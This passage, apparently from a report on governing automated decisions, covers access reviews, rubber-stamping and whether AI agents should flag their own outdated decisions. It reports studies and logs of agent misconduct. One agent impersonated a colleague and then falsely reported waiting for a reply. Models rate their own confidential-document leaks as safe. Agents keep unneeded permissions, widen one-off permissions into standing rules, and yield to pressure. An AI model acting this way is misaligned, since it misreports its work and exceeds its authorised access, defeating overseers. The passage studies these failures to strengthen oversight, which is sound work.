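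The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets no fixed interval for checking a model. The timing depends on factors such as the model's purpose, how often it changes and what data the bank has. The guidance advises banks to monitor their models and compare the outputs with actual outcomes. If a model performs badly, it suggests adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model, but doesn't mention the decisions the model has already made. It also describes an inventory of the models a bank uses, but not a list of the decisions that depend on each one.

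The guidance is not binding. According to the bulletin that accompanied it, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, which is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are changing quickly.

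OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a separate framework in November to help examiners assess those systems. The OCC now uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, following a recent executive order. One of the framework's six parts concerns a bank's ability to "detect, contain, recover from, and remediate" failures. An examiner could reasonably use that part to ask what the bank did for customers after an agent failed. But the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

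Suppose a fault causes a fraud-detection agent to freeze 2,000 customers' accounts. Neither the April guidance nor the November framework requires the bank to repair the agent or review the freezes, although other laws may. A bank that wants its staff to review them has to write that step into its own procedures.

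## Who carries out the review, and how it turns into automatic approval

A bank whose procedures require reviews still has to choose reviewers and make sure they examine the cases. Companies have had both problems with access reviews, in which they ask someone to confirm or remove each existing permission.

A large company runs an access review as a campaign. Software collects the current permissions, divides them among managers and the owners of each system, and sends every reviewer a list. Each line names a person and a permission, which the reviewer approves or denies. The contractor's manager would see one line for the customer database, perhaps among others for a shared mailbox and the holiday calendar. DataBee's *Reviewing Access (The Review Queue)*, the instructions for one such product, shows that reviewers also see how the person got the access, when that person last signed in, and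 how often they signed in over the past 30 and 90 days.

### What the standards require

The US standards agency NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53, updated to release 5.2.0 in August 2025 (NIST, 2025). Control AC-2 requires an organisation to review its accounts, and AC-6(7) requires it to review people's privileges "to validate the need for such privileges" and to remove or reassign them where necessary (current wording reproduced in FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance*). Each organisation sets its own interval for both reviews. NIST explains, in text reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, that the reviewer should determine whether the rationale for a privilege remains valid. The reviewer can do this only if somebody recorded the rationale.

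FedRAMP, the US government programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, used to set the review interval itself. Microsoft's *Configure identity access controls to meet FedRAMP High Impact level* gives it as one month for privileged accounts and six months for the rest. According to FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)*, the programme no longer sets a value for AC-2. The 2026 rules in its *Identity and Access Management* (2026) call for companies to grant access only when somebody needs it and to review this arrangement "persistently".

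The PCI Security Standards Council's current *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) requires companies that handle payment cards to review all user accounts, including those of outside suppliers, at least every six months. They must correct any inappropriate access, and management must acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. This rule, Requirement 7.2.4 as quoted by myctrl.tools, has been compulsory since 31 March 2025.

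Six months is a maximum, and it may be too long for sensitive systems. In the earlier example, the best interval for the customer database was 63 days, and reviewing it every six months instead would raise the total cost of reviews and unneeded access by about 60%.

An auditor can easily confirm that a review took place on time and that a manager signed it, but the signature doesn't show whether the manager read the list of decisions. A review becomes automatic approval, or rubber-stamping, when reviewers confirm decisions without examining them.

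### Why managers approve almost everything

Groll (2025) reports figures from a quarterly access review at a European organisation with more than 15,000 employees. The 855 reviewers had 71,464 permissions to decide on. They kept 93.9%, removed 1.2%, and left 4.8% undecided. A company that sells tools for these reviews helped with the study, but the counts come from the organisation's own records.

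For *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (2024), Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues asked ten specialists what share of permissions in medium-sized and large organisations are unneeded. Their average estimate was 22.8%. If that were true of Groll's organisation, its reviewers would have removed only about one unneeded permission in twenty. But the specialists were guessing about other organisations, and an organisation that reviews access every quarter should have fewer unneeded permissions left to find.

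The workload alone makes careful review unlikely. Groll's reviewers had an average of 84 permissions each. At half an hour per permission, as in the earlier examples, a manager would spend 42 hours every quarter on reviews in addition to their main job, compared with 14 minutes at ten seconds per permission.

Some organisations make this problem worse by holding reviews more often. Baumer and colleagues explain that many rules require only a yearly review, but some organisations run one every quarter in case too few managers take part in any single round. One specialist told them that managers filter out the reminder emails and never read them.

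Reviewers also lack context. A manager may not recognize a permission's name or know what it allows, and looking it up is slow. *An Inverse Approach to Windows' Resource-Based Permission Mechanism* (2023) found that checking one user's rights to ten folders with the standard Windows tool took 14.47 minutes on average, and the check doesn't show whether the user needs that access. Better displays save time but don't necessarily prevent mistakes. *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov, 2014) compared a new interface with two commercial ones in a study of 340 people. The new interface made reviews more efficient in five of seven tasks, but more accurate in only one and less accurate in another.

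Baumer and colleagues point out that a reviewer who mistakenly removes access takes the blame alone, while one who mistakenly approves it shares the blame with everyone who approved it before.

In the earlier contractor example, a mistaken approval costs $3,000 and a mistaken removal costs $300, so the company should remove access if the chance that it is unneeded is above 9%. Suppose the manager bears the whole $300, through a delayed project and an angry call, but expects to be blamed for only 1% of the $3,000. The manager will then keep the access unless that chance is above 91%.

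A company can bring these thresholds closer together by making removal easy to undo. If it disables access for two weeks before deleting it, and the help desk can restore it in minutes, a mistaken removal causes the manager much less trouble. Approving should also take as much effort as denying. DataBee prompts reviewers for a written justification when they deny access, and if approval takes a single click, a tired manager has another reason to approve.

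Requiring reasons for approval has limits too. One of Baumer's specialists worked at an organisation that made reviewers write a note for each permission, and one reviewer entered question marks every time.

### Recommendations, groups and automatic removal

Software can take over some of this work by recommending an answer, usually based on whether the person has used the access and whether colleagues in similar jobs have it. Both are useful clues, but they fail in predictable ways. Groll's dissertation mentions a back-office employee who submits a balance sheet once a year. Usage data would make that permission look unnecessary for most of the year. A contractor who still browses the customer database out of curiosity would appear to need it. If a whole team kept its access after a project ended, comparing its members with each other would make the leftover access look normal.

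Grouping similar items reduces the number of decisions. When an employee leaves, for example, a manager can remove all their permissions at once. Okta's review software can group items by person or by system, according to longform.social. But grouping also lets a reviewer approve fifty permissions with one click, so a group should contain only permissions that would all be kept or all be removed.

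Pathlock, another supplier, lets a company withdraw access automatically if the reviewer hasn't confirmed it by the end of the campaign. In Groll's data, reviewers left 3,461 permissions undecided, nearly four times as many as they removed, and automatic removal could have ended those too. But it can't correct an approval given without thought, just as an expiry date does little if legislators renew a law without scrutiny.

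Microsoft tried to improve reviewers' decisions with its Access Review Agent, which gave managers recommendations they could discuss with a language model in Microsoft Teams before deciding. The agent handled at most 35 decisions per review, so Groll's organisation would have had to split its campaign into more than 2,000 reviews. The agent also didn't cover Microsoft's own administrator roles, where a mistaken approval can do the most damage.

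The agent's evidence included decisions from earlier reviews, which help if the earlier reviewers were careful. If they approved everything automatically, their approvals still look like repeated confirmation that the access is needed.

When Microsoft withdrew the preview in March 2026 instead of releasing the agent generally, it said it would apply the customer feedback and what it had learned to its ordinary access reviews. It didn't say what customers had disliked, which could have been the recommendations, the 35-decision limit or the price, so the withdrawal is poor evidence about whether AI advice makes access reviews better or worse.

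### How people respond to a wrong suggestion

Baumer and colleagues tested how suggestions affect reviewers in an experiment with 102 participants from a German university setting, mostly students of business informatics and IT security. Each managed an imaginary marketing department and reviewed 160 permissions, using a page that described what every team did. Half the permissions were unneeded. The software preselected "accept" on every line for one group, "reject" on every line for another, and nothing for the third. Two of the four researchers work for Nexis, whose software the experiment used.

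Judging by the published averages, people with no preselection kept about 20 of the 80 unneeded permissions and removed about 8 of the 80 needed ones. They kept too much even though half the permissions should have been removed and nobody would complain about a removal. The researchers suggest that people are reluctant to change an existing arrangement.

Reviews took 19 minutes on average when the software preselected "accept", 21 when it preselected "reject", and 26 when it preselected neither. People removed more when "reject" was preselected, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups.

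The researchers then regrouped the answers according to whether each preselection happened to be right.

| Preselection | Unneeded permissions kept, out of 80 | Needed permissions removed, out of 80 | Wrong answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 16 | 7 | 14% |
| None | 20 | 8 | 18% |
| Always wrong | 21 | 13 | 21% |

People overrode about four in five wrong preselections, but they also made many mistakes when the preselection was right. A wrong "accept" made little difference, perhaps because people already tended to keep access. With a wrong "reject", they removed 13 needed permissions, up from 8.

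A real AI recommendation could have a stronger effect than the preselection in the experiment. Every line had the same preselection, so attentive participants could see that it wasn't based on the case. A recommendation that cites the person's last login and job title looks like the result of an investigation. The students also had a page with the right answers, while a manager may have nothing to check the advice against. Galetta and Hofmann's warning about officials who press the final button applies most to reviewers who can't check the advice.

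One possible remedy, which the experiment didn't test, is to ask for the reviewer's answer before showing the recommendation. This should prevent simple copying, and it lets the company see how often the advice changes an answer and whether the change is an improvement. But it loses most of the time the software saves, and a hurried manager may enter a guess and then switch to whatever the software recommends. It makes most sense for a short list of sensitive permissions.

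A company can test this on its own reviewers by showing the advice first to half of them and second to the other half, with some deliberately wrong recommendations in both groups. If reviewers who see the advice first accept 26% of the wrong recommendations, the company would need about 250 wrong recommendations in each group, spread over many reviewers, to have a good chance of detecting a drop to 16% among those who see it second.

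### Reviewing what AI agents may do

AI agents hold permissions, and companies have begun to include them in access reviews. Okta's *Certify AI agents* describes two kinds of campaign. In one, the reviewer starts with an application linked to an agent and checks which people can use it. In the other, the reviewer starts with the agent and checks which resources it can reach. A company needs both, because if the migration agent can read the whole customer database, anyone who can give the agent instructions may be able to learn what the database contains, even if they can't access it themselves.

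The standards are looser for software accounts than for people's accounts. WithPCI explains that under PCI DSS, a company uses its own risk analysis to decide how often to review application and system accounts. This rule would presumably cover an AI agent's account when the agent works under its own identity. FedRAMP's 2026 rules cover both user and non-user accounts.

An agent never resigns or moves to another department, so no personnel change will alert reviewers that its access should end. Usage data can also mislead, because an agent that scans every folder each night uses all its permissions every day, whether or not the scan has any purpose. The record for each agent should therefore name its task and a person who answers for it, and that person's departure should trigger a review. The agent shouldn't confirm its own access, since it would be judging its own work.

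Even a monthly campaign is too slow for permissions that an agent needs for only a few minutes. In *CreepScope*, the simulated agent kept some permissions it no longer needed unless they were withdrawn after every step. Software should handle those withdrawals so that human reviewers can concentrate on permissions an agent holds for weeks, such as the migration agent's access to the database.

### Choosing the reviewer

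Whoever made the original decision knows the case but may not want to admit a mistake. This matters more when the decision was wrong from the start than when it has gone out of date. A manager who approved the contractor's access in January can end it in June without admitting a mistake, because the January decision was right. A moderator who misjudged a pair of genuine sandals would have to overrule their own judgement, so somebody else should review that case.

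Independence doesn't help if the reviewer lacks the facts. In Groll's data, a manager removed permissions from two employees who had left the company, while a system administrator approved four of their other permissions because nobody had told the administrator they were gone. The Missouri Office of Administration allows a state agency's systems staff, internal auditors or outside auditors to review accounts. These reviewers could spot an account unused for a year, but they wouldn't know whether the contractor's migration had finished.

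It is best for two people to share the review of the contractor's access. The project manager reports whether the migration is complete. The database owner, who would have to answer for a breach and has less to lose from a delay to the project, decides whether the remaining work justifies access to every customer's records.

A second model can check every permission cheaply, but it can't determine whether the migration is over unless somebody has recorded that. It is more useful as a screen, like the quick check suggested earlier for suspended sellers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 permissions should end, and a model selects 200 for human review, including 40 of those 50. Reviewing only the 200 saves money and may also hold the reviewer's attention better, because one permission in five should end instead of one in twenty.

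The company should record the other 800 as screened by a model, without claiming that a manager confirmed them. Under PCI DSS it still has to review every user account, so it can use the screen to choose which accounts get the most time, but not to skip the rest.

For the quarantined laptop, evidence matters more than the reviewer's independence. The technician who approved the quarantine can also lift it after wiping the machine, since the result doesn't depend on their opinion. A model shouldn't release the laptop by itself, but it can put the machines most likely to be clean at the top of the technician's list.

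In the seller's case, running the same model on the same photograph would probably repeat the mistake. Another model may catch it, and a person who can ask for an invoice should then decide. That person shouldn't report to whoever has to keep the number of successful appeals low. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance on checking AI decisions, tells organisations to give reviewers independence, training, a manageable caseload and the standing to influence senior managers.

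An outside body is even more independent, but it may not be able to find out what the model did. *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in The UK Administrative Justice* (Alshehri, 2026) found that British bodies that review automated government decisions face a lack of transparency, gaps in the rules and a shortage of expertise. If the marketplace sends the seller's case to such a body, it should include the decision record.

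### Why a low reversal rate proves nothing

Suppose two companies each review 10,000 permissions and remove 120, or 1.2%. A careful team at each company then checks a random sample of 300 approved permissions. The first company's team finds one that should have ended, and the second company's team finds 24.

The first company has therefore missed about 33 unneeded permissions and the second about 790. If all the removals were right, the first review caught about 78% of the permissions that should have ended and the second only 13%, although their reversal rates are identical. A rate of 1.2% can mean that triggers and earlier reviews had already removed most unneeded access, or that managers approved permissions without checking them.

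The comparison is more reliable for the second company. The first company's single error in a sample of 300 is consistent with as many as 180 missed permissions. If it missed that many, it caught only 40%, so it needs a larger sample before it relies on the better figure. Both companies should also check some of the 120 removals. A high reversal rate does not prove that the reviewer was careful, since one participant in Baumer's experiment removed all 160 permissions, including the 80 that people needed.

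### Planted items and time per item

A careful sample measures the whole campaign but provides little information about any one manager. To test individual managers, the company can plant items with known answers. For example, it could withdraw the contractor's access but leave the line on the manager's list, so that a mistaken approval does no harm. If a manager approves all five such items, they are probably approving automatically, because someone who catches 70% of unneeded permissions would miss all five only about once in 400 times.

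The list should also include planted permissions that people clearly still need, because otherwise a manager who denies everything would pass. The planted items should be about as hard to judge as real ones, since an account named "test user" would catch only managers who aren't reading at all. Managers should know that the company plants items, but not which ones. Just two planted items per reviewer would have given Groll's organisation 1,710 results, enough to estimate its overall error rate precisely.

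The company can also use planted items to test reliance on AI, by attaching a wrong recommendation to some of them and counting how often reviewers accept it. The ICO suggests similar "mystery shopping" exercises, in which the organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information. It also expects organisations to log every case in which a reviewer overrides the AI, and the reason. If the log contains no overrides, that is a reason to test reviewers with planted items.

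Time per item can expose only the most extreme cases. Baumer and colleagues found no significant link between how long people took and how accurate they were. They measured accuracy by averaging the share of needed permissions still in place and the share of unneeded permissions that nobody had. But the six people who finished within six minutes, or about two seconds per permission, averaged 77.1%, compared with 91.2% for all participants. Approving the whole list would have scored 87.2%, so by this measure the six left the department worse off, on average, than if nobody had reviewed the list.

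Participants could judge their own performance fairly well. Their self-ratings correlated with their actual accuracy at 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect match. It is easy to ask managers the same question, but a manager whose boss reads the answers has a reason to be less frank than a student.

### Comparing reviewers with each other

Groll describes a way to look for suspicious approvals without reviewing every case again. Software trains a small model to predict each reviewer's decisions. The models of all the other reviewers then vote on each approval, and models based on more similar cases get more weight. If less than 60% of the weighted vote favours keeping a permission, the software flags the approval.

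It marked 33 of the 34,744 approvals on one large system, and specialists confirmed that 30 were mistakes. Some reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly. The researchers chose a strict setting to keep the list short, so 30 is only the minimum number of mistakes.

The first version hardly worked because the models had learned from decisions that were nearly all approvals, so they voted to approve almost everything. Giving more weight to relevant experience helped, but the method still depends on some managers reviewing carefully. It can identify a manager who approves what colleagues would remove, but if all the managers approve automatically, their models will agree and the method will detect no problem.

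When a reviewer fails these tests, the company has to review that person's past approvals again as a batch, as it would the output of a faulty model. The ICO expects organisations to have a process for overturning decisions when one reviewer has gone wrong. The people who ran the review shouldn't run the tests. PCI DSS applies this principle to some security work at service providers. Under WithPCI's *12.4.2 Additional requirement for service providers only*, someone other than the person responsible for a task, such as reading the daily logs, has to check every three months that it is being done properly.

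## Whether AI agents should flag their own out-of-date decisions

A company can also ask the AI agent that made or recommended a decision to watch for signs that the decision is out of date. The agent would flag the decision for someone else to review. An agent here means a language model with its instructions, tools and stored records, since the model alone keeps no information about a case after the session ends.

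### The case for self-flagging

An AI agent may already have the reasons for its decision. When a moderation agent suspends a seller for offering used cosmetics, it records the listing and the rule, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the case later as a new reviewer would. The agent may also be the first to learn of new facts. If the marketplace relaxes the rule, the agent applies the new version to incoming listings that same day, perhaps months before anyone thinks about the old suspensions. An agent that copies customer records to a new system processes the last record before the project manager reports that the migration is over.

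Checking is usually cheap. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) reports running 23,440 short tasks with AI agents, most of which had some form of memory, for $42.57, about a fifth of a cent each. Careful checks of long histories cost more. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports using about 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per case for its own method of rechecking an agent's memory, and about 2 million for a more accurate one. At $1 per million tokens, a case would cost 50 cents to $2, still far less than the $40 for half an hour of a manager's time.

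These advantages help only if the agent notices that a new fact undermines an old decision and then judges that decision fairly. Researchers have tested both.

### Noticing that something has changed

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether language models notice that an earlier statement no longer holds when nobody says so. In their main example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, with the two remarks buried in a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens. Each scenario comes with three kinds of question:

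- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work
- a question with a false premise, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day"
- an open question, such as a request for a commuting plan for the week

In half the scenarios, the new remark is about the same fact as the old one, such as when someone who lived in Seattle sets up utilities in Portland. In the other half, the change is indirect, as with the broken leg.

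| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, indirect change | GPT-5.4, same fact | GPT-5.4, indirect change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 92% | 69% | 35% | 9% |
| Open | 71% | 55% | 29% | 17% |
| False premise | 30% | 14% | 2% | 2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of the language models, 55.2%. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%.

The false-premise questions are probably the closest to an agent's everyday work with standing decisions. A colleague who asks the agent to draft the monthly letter to suspended sellers assumes that every suspension still holds, and an agent that accepts the assumption will write the letters without flagging any that are out of date. A scheduled check is more like the direct question, so an organisation that wants flags should ask the agent whether a decision still holds instead of waiting for it to raise the issue.

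Giving an agent a memory isn't enough to ensure that it notices when its decisions are out of date. Chao and colleagues found that when new evidence arrived, the memory system LightMem retrieved the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases, but classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

An agent may not use a current fact even when it has retrieved it. Mishra and Mishra gave agents tasks such as paying a refund after the customer had agreed to a new amount. In 55 cases, a memory search gave an agent running GPT-4.1 mini the current value, but the agent acted on it in only 30. The true number may be slightly higher, because the scoring software missed some cases where the agent had reformatted the value. The search often returned the old value as well, with nothing to show which was newer. In a later check with Claude Sonnet 5, the agent completed 75% of customer-support tasks with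 this kind of memory and all of them with a memory that overwrote old values.

An explicit check helps when the change is indirect. Xiong and colleagues used the half of STALE that covers indirect changes to test agents that rejoin a team after an absence. Gemini 3 Flash answered 70% of the questions correctly with its stored memory alone, and 89% when a separate step compared each memory with what had happened in the meantime. The same step raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 22% to 54% and Qwen3.5-122B from 28% to 52%. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table because the set-up was different. In another benchmark, where new information explicitly replaced the old, the extra step brought no consistent gain.

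Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, found that a model checking a draft answer tends to miss unstated assumptions. For example, a list of weekend activities can depend on the user living in Seattle without mentioning it. GPT-5.5 caught only 38% of the outdated assumptions behind answers to open questions. Sun and He therefore added a check that starts from each known change and tests whether the draft conflicts with it. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 73.6% on the whole of STALE with their latest version of this audit, compared with 68.6% with an earlier version.

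This suggests that an agent reviewing standing decisions should start from what has changed. Telling it that "the rule on used cosmetics changed on 3 May" is better than giving it a pile of old suspensions and asking it to look for anything out of date.

An agent that notices an out-of-date decision also has to act on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had the AI model Claude annotate the full logs of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged some problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it can't show how often flagging a problem prevents failure.

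In another log that the same researchers describe, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the chat account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The evidence of the mistake was on the screen, but nothing in the process made the agent stop and check.

### Judging its own decision

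In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models judge their own actions as strictly as they judge the same actions presented by a user. Ten models rated actions such as changing code and forwarding confidential documents. The same action appeared sometimes in a user's message in a new session, and sometimes as something the model itself had produced, either just before or in an earlier turn. The models tended to rate the action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own.

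The coding test shows how much this can matter, because the researchers could check the model's ratings against whether each code change passed its tests. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working change gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.99 when the model rated the code in a new session, 0.92 when the code appeared in the model's earlier turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in one response. The model therefore ranked about 1 pair in 100 wrongly in a new session, compared with 8 to 11 in the other two cases.

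Ratings were inflated mostly for code that failed, which is where a flag would be most useful. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a simulated leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new session, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Longer reasoning did not consistently help.

Telling a model that it had written the code typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of 10. The bias came mainly from where the code appeared in the conversation, and a new session largely avoids it. Standing decisions are usually reviewed long after the original session has ended, so most reviews should avoid much of the bias. But it could return if an agent works in one conversation for months, or if its software loads old decisions as the agent's own earlier messages. Khullar and colleagues did not test long tasks of this kind. They found that models often rated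 other models' code without this bias, so a company has to test an agent on that agent's own past decisions to detect it.

An older experiment found a similar tendency to keep first answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it reconsider. The model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was shown. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias, the tendency to rate an option more highly because one chose it.

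The bias vanished when the researchers said that the first answer came from another model. This seems to conflict with the small effect of stated authorship in Khullar's tests, but the tasks, models and layouts differed. A cautious design would start a new session and hide the earlier verdict.

Hiding the verdict, however, makes the model more likely to give in to opposing advice. Kumaran and colleagues also gave the model advice that supposedly came from another model. When the advice contradicted its first answer, the model switched in 39% of cases with that answer on display and in 85% with it hidden. Opposing advice reduced its confidence about 2.6 times as much as a correct probability calculation would have. Even when the researchers described the adviser as right only half the time, which makes the advice uninformative, the model usually switched unless its initial confidence was above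 77%. Anyone who hides the earlier verdict from a model should therefore also hide any demands to reverse it.

Researchers have also tested AI models for escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, had OpenAI's o4-mini play a finance executive who invests in one of two company divisions and later divides another $20 million between them. If the chosen division had done badly, the model gave it $4.65 million on average when the first investment was its own and $5.18 million when a predecessor had made it. People in the original version of this experiment, by contrast, were most likely to persist when the failing choice was their own.

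The model behaved very differently when the researchers gave it a personal stake. In this version, the executive had championed a division for over 20 years, held stock options tied to it, and faced a divorce and college fees. The model gave the failing division 69% of a $50 million budget. The experiment had no comparison group without these pressures, so it can't show which of them mattered.

Barkett and colleagues also report that pairs of agents kept backing the failing division in 99.2% of trials when they decided as equals, and in 46.2% when one decided and the other advised. The paper gives the same figures as the average share of money that one division received in each group, but it reports a combined average of 48.7%, which is impossible. Until the difference between the groups is confirmed, it is safer to give the checking agent no reputation to defend, and not to let two agents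 settle a flag by talking it over.

Training may reduce these biases. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, trained models on examples that separated the facts about an option from whether the model had chosen it. Choice-supportive bias fell by 81.5% in a memory test and by 94.3% when the models evaluated options. A company should therefore measure the bias in each new model before assuming it is still there.

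### Flagging the seller's suspension

An agent should flag its out-of-date decisions but not change them. *StaleBench* (2026) shows the danger of letting an agent do both. It tested a memory system in which a language model could delete outdated entries. With GLM-4.6, the system gave the best results of the four methods tested and lost every version of only 1.3% of facts, but a smaller model deleted facts that were still needed. If the agent only flags decisions, a mistaken flag takes up a reviewer's time but leaves the decision in place.

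For the seller suspended over used cosmetics, the process could run as follows.

1. When the rule changes, ordinary software finds every suspension whose record cites the old rule or has a matching watch condition.
2. The software opens a new session and gives the model the listing, other relevant facts about the seller and the current rules. It leaves out the suspension, the original reasoning and any messages that ask for a reversal.
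3. The model answers a direct question: would these facts justify a suspension today?
4. The software compares the answer with the account's actual status. If the model wouldn't suspend the seller, the software creates a flag that names the new rule, its date and the evidence.
5. A moderator who didn't handle the original case receives the flag with a deadline. The suspension continues until the moderator lifts it or its own expiry date arrives.

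The software should also supply the dates. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four small Qwen3 models an outdated note alongside correct, current information. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, never followed the plain note but always followed a version made to look newer and more credible. Dating the note just one day later than the current information sharply increased errors. Larger models may be harder to mislead, but all four of these small models were almost always right when the conflict had been settled before they saw the information. Software can settle such a conflict between two versions of a marketplace rule.

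A model may infer that an account is suspended just from being asked about it. The marketplace can prevent this by mixing in active accounts with similar listings. If the model would suspend many of those too, it is applying a stricter standard than the marketplace does, and its failure to flag the existing suspensions is little evidence that they should stand.

The facts in step 2 have to cover every recorded reason for the suspension. If buyers also reported that the seller took their money and sent nothing, the new cosmetics rule doesn't settle the case. The moderator should also see the full record, preferably before the model's answer, because suggestions can easily sway human reviewers.

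This process would help the seller of the genuine sandals less. No rule has changed in that case, and hiding the verdict stops the model from favoring its first answer but doesn't fix the weakness that made it misread the photograph. Self-flagging is therefore better at finding decisions that have gone out of date than decisions that were wrong from the start.

### Too many flags

An agent that checks thousands of decisions could bury its reviewers in flags. To decide which ones are worth sending, let p be the chance that the decision should end, h the harm per day if it wrongly continues, D the number of days until the next scheduled review, and c the cost of examining the flag. If the reviewer decides correctly, the flag is worthwhile when

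p × h × D > c.

The suspended seller loses $20 a day, and a review costs $40. If the next review is 90 days away, the agent should flag the suspension when p, the probability that it is out of date, is above about 2%. If the review is five days away, the threshold rises to 40%, so most doubts can wait until then. For an unneeded permission that does $2 of harm a day, the threshold at 90 days is about 22%.

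A model's estimate of p may be poor, so the marketplace should compare it with what reviewers decided about earlier flags. The marketplace may want a higher threshold than the formula gives, because if only one flag in 40 is correct, moderators will soon start dismissing flags unread. Once a moderator has rejected a flag, the agent shouldn't raise it again without a new fact.

### Pressure from people who want a reversal

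Sellers suspended by an AI agent have an incentive to persuade it that its decision is out of date, and language models often back down when someone complains. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) found that a complaint alone lowered agents' confidence as much when their work was right as when it was wrong. In a test where agents reviewed code changes, mistaken reversals almost disappeared when the agent recorded its checks before reading the complaint.

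The record of a seller's suspension can list the evidence separately from the verdict. For example, it can include the supplier's denial, on 12 March, that it had issued the seller's invoice. A new session can then include that check without the verdict. The model doesn't need to see a later message from the seller that only calls the suspension unfair, since it adds no evidence, but it should see another invoice once staff have confirmed it.

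### Answers that change by chance

Repeated checks will also produce some false flags by chance. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of rejecting a correct suspension each time it reviews the case. If the marketplace runs the check weekly and the answers are independent, 79% of correct suspensions will receive at least one false flag within a year. If the marketplace runs the check twice each week and raises a flag only when both runs reject the suspension, the figure falls to about 5%. Real answers are not fully independent, so the second run will help less than this.

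*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that models making a series of decisions changed their beliefs too much in response to each new batch of data. An agent that can reverse its own decisions might therefore suspend and restore the same marketplace seller several times as new information arrives. If the agent can only flag a decision, the account stays as it is while a person considers the evidence. The marketplace can also require each flag to name a specific change since the last review, which rules out flags raised only because the agent answered the same question differently.

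### When silence looks like approval

If an agent checks every suspension and flags 5% of them, managers may conclude that the other 95% are fine and cancel their scheduled reviews. Whether that is reasonable depends on what share of outdated decisions the agent catches.

Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 suspensions, 50 of which should end, and its agent wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the agent catches 80% of the 50, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's average on STALE's direct questions, it misses 10, and about 1.1% of the unflagged suspensions should end. If it catches only 22%, Gemini's average on the false-premise questions, it misses 39, and about 4.1% of the unflagged suspensions should end, which is only slightly below the original 5%.

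A missing flag can mean that the agent never checked the decision. The agent's log should therefore distinguish between "checked and found no change" and "not checked", and list the evidence the agent read. Scheduled reviews should continue, and people should examine a random sample of unflagged decisions to estimate how many out-of-date ones the agent misses.

### Decisions about the agent's own access

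An agent's own permissions need stricter rules, because continued access makes its tasks easier. If its training rewards finished tasks, the agent may learn to keep any permission that could save a step, even if it doesn't want power.

An agent's notes can also turn a limited permission into a general one. *The Memory Trap* (2026) examined notes that models saved about permissions they had received. Between 69% and 94% of the notes by Claude models stated a standing rule, compared with 15% of those by GPT-5.6. If a user lets an agent skip a confirmation once, the agent could later skip all of them.

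After a user told GPT-5.6 to prioritise speed on one task, the model's notes from that session raised its rate of unsafe actions on later tasks from 18% to 30% in one test and from 15% to 31% in another. When the model received the session transcript instead of the notes, the rate stayed close to its level with no memory. The company should therefore store the user's exact words and the expiry date of each permission outside the agent's notes, and ordinary software should enforce the date.

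Some models already decline to act on their own records in some cases. In Mishra and Mishra's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes retained the new refund amount but declined to pay it and asked for a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence for the amount was its own earlier messages repeating what the user had said. This lowered its score, but an agent should ask for confirmation when its only proof of a permission is a note it wrote itself.

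A simple rule is that an agent may give up access but not extend it. When the migration agent reports that it has copied the last customer record, software can disable its database access immediately. This is an exception to the principle that an agent should flag a decision without making it, and it is safe because the company can restore the access within minutes if the report was wrong. A person should still approve the removal of access that protects other people, such as a security agent's permission to read login records or a backup program's access to the database.

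If an agent reports that it still needs access to a database, the report goes to the person responsible for the agent, and access ends on its expiry date unless that person extends it. The same applies to restrictions on the agent. It can report that a ban on outside emails is delaying its work, but repeating the report shouldn't count as further evidence.

If an agent doesn't flag its own access as out of date, reviewers should not treat that as evidence that the access is still justified. The person who grants the access should also list the events that trigger a review, because an agent that writes its own list could omit the event that should end its access.

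### A duty to flag or permission to flag

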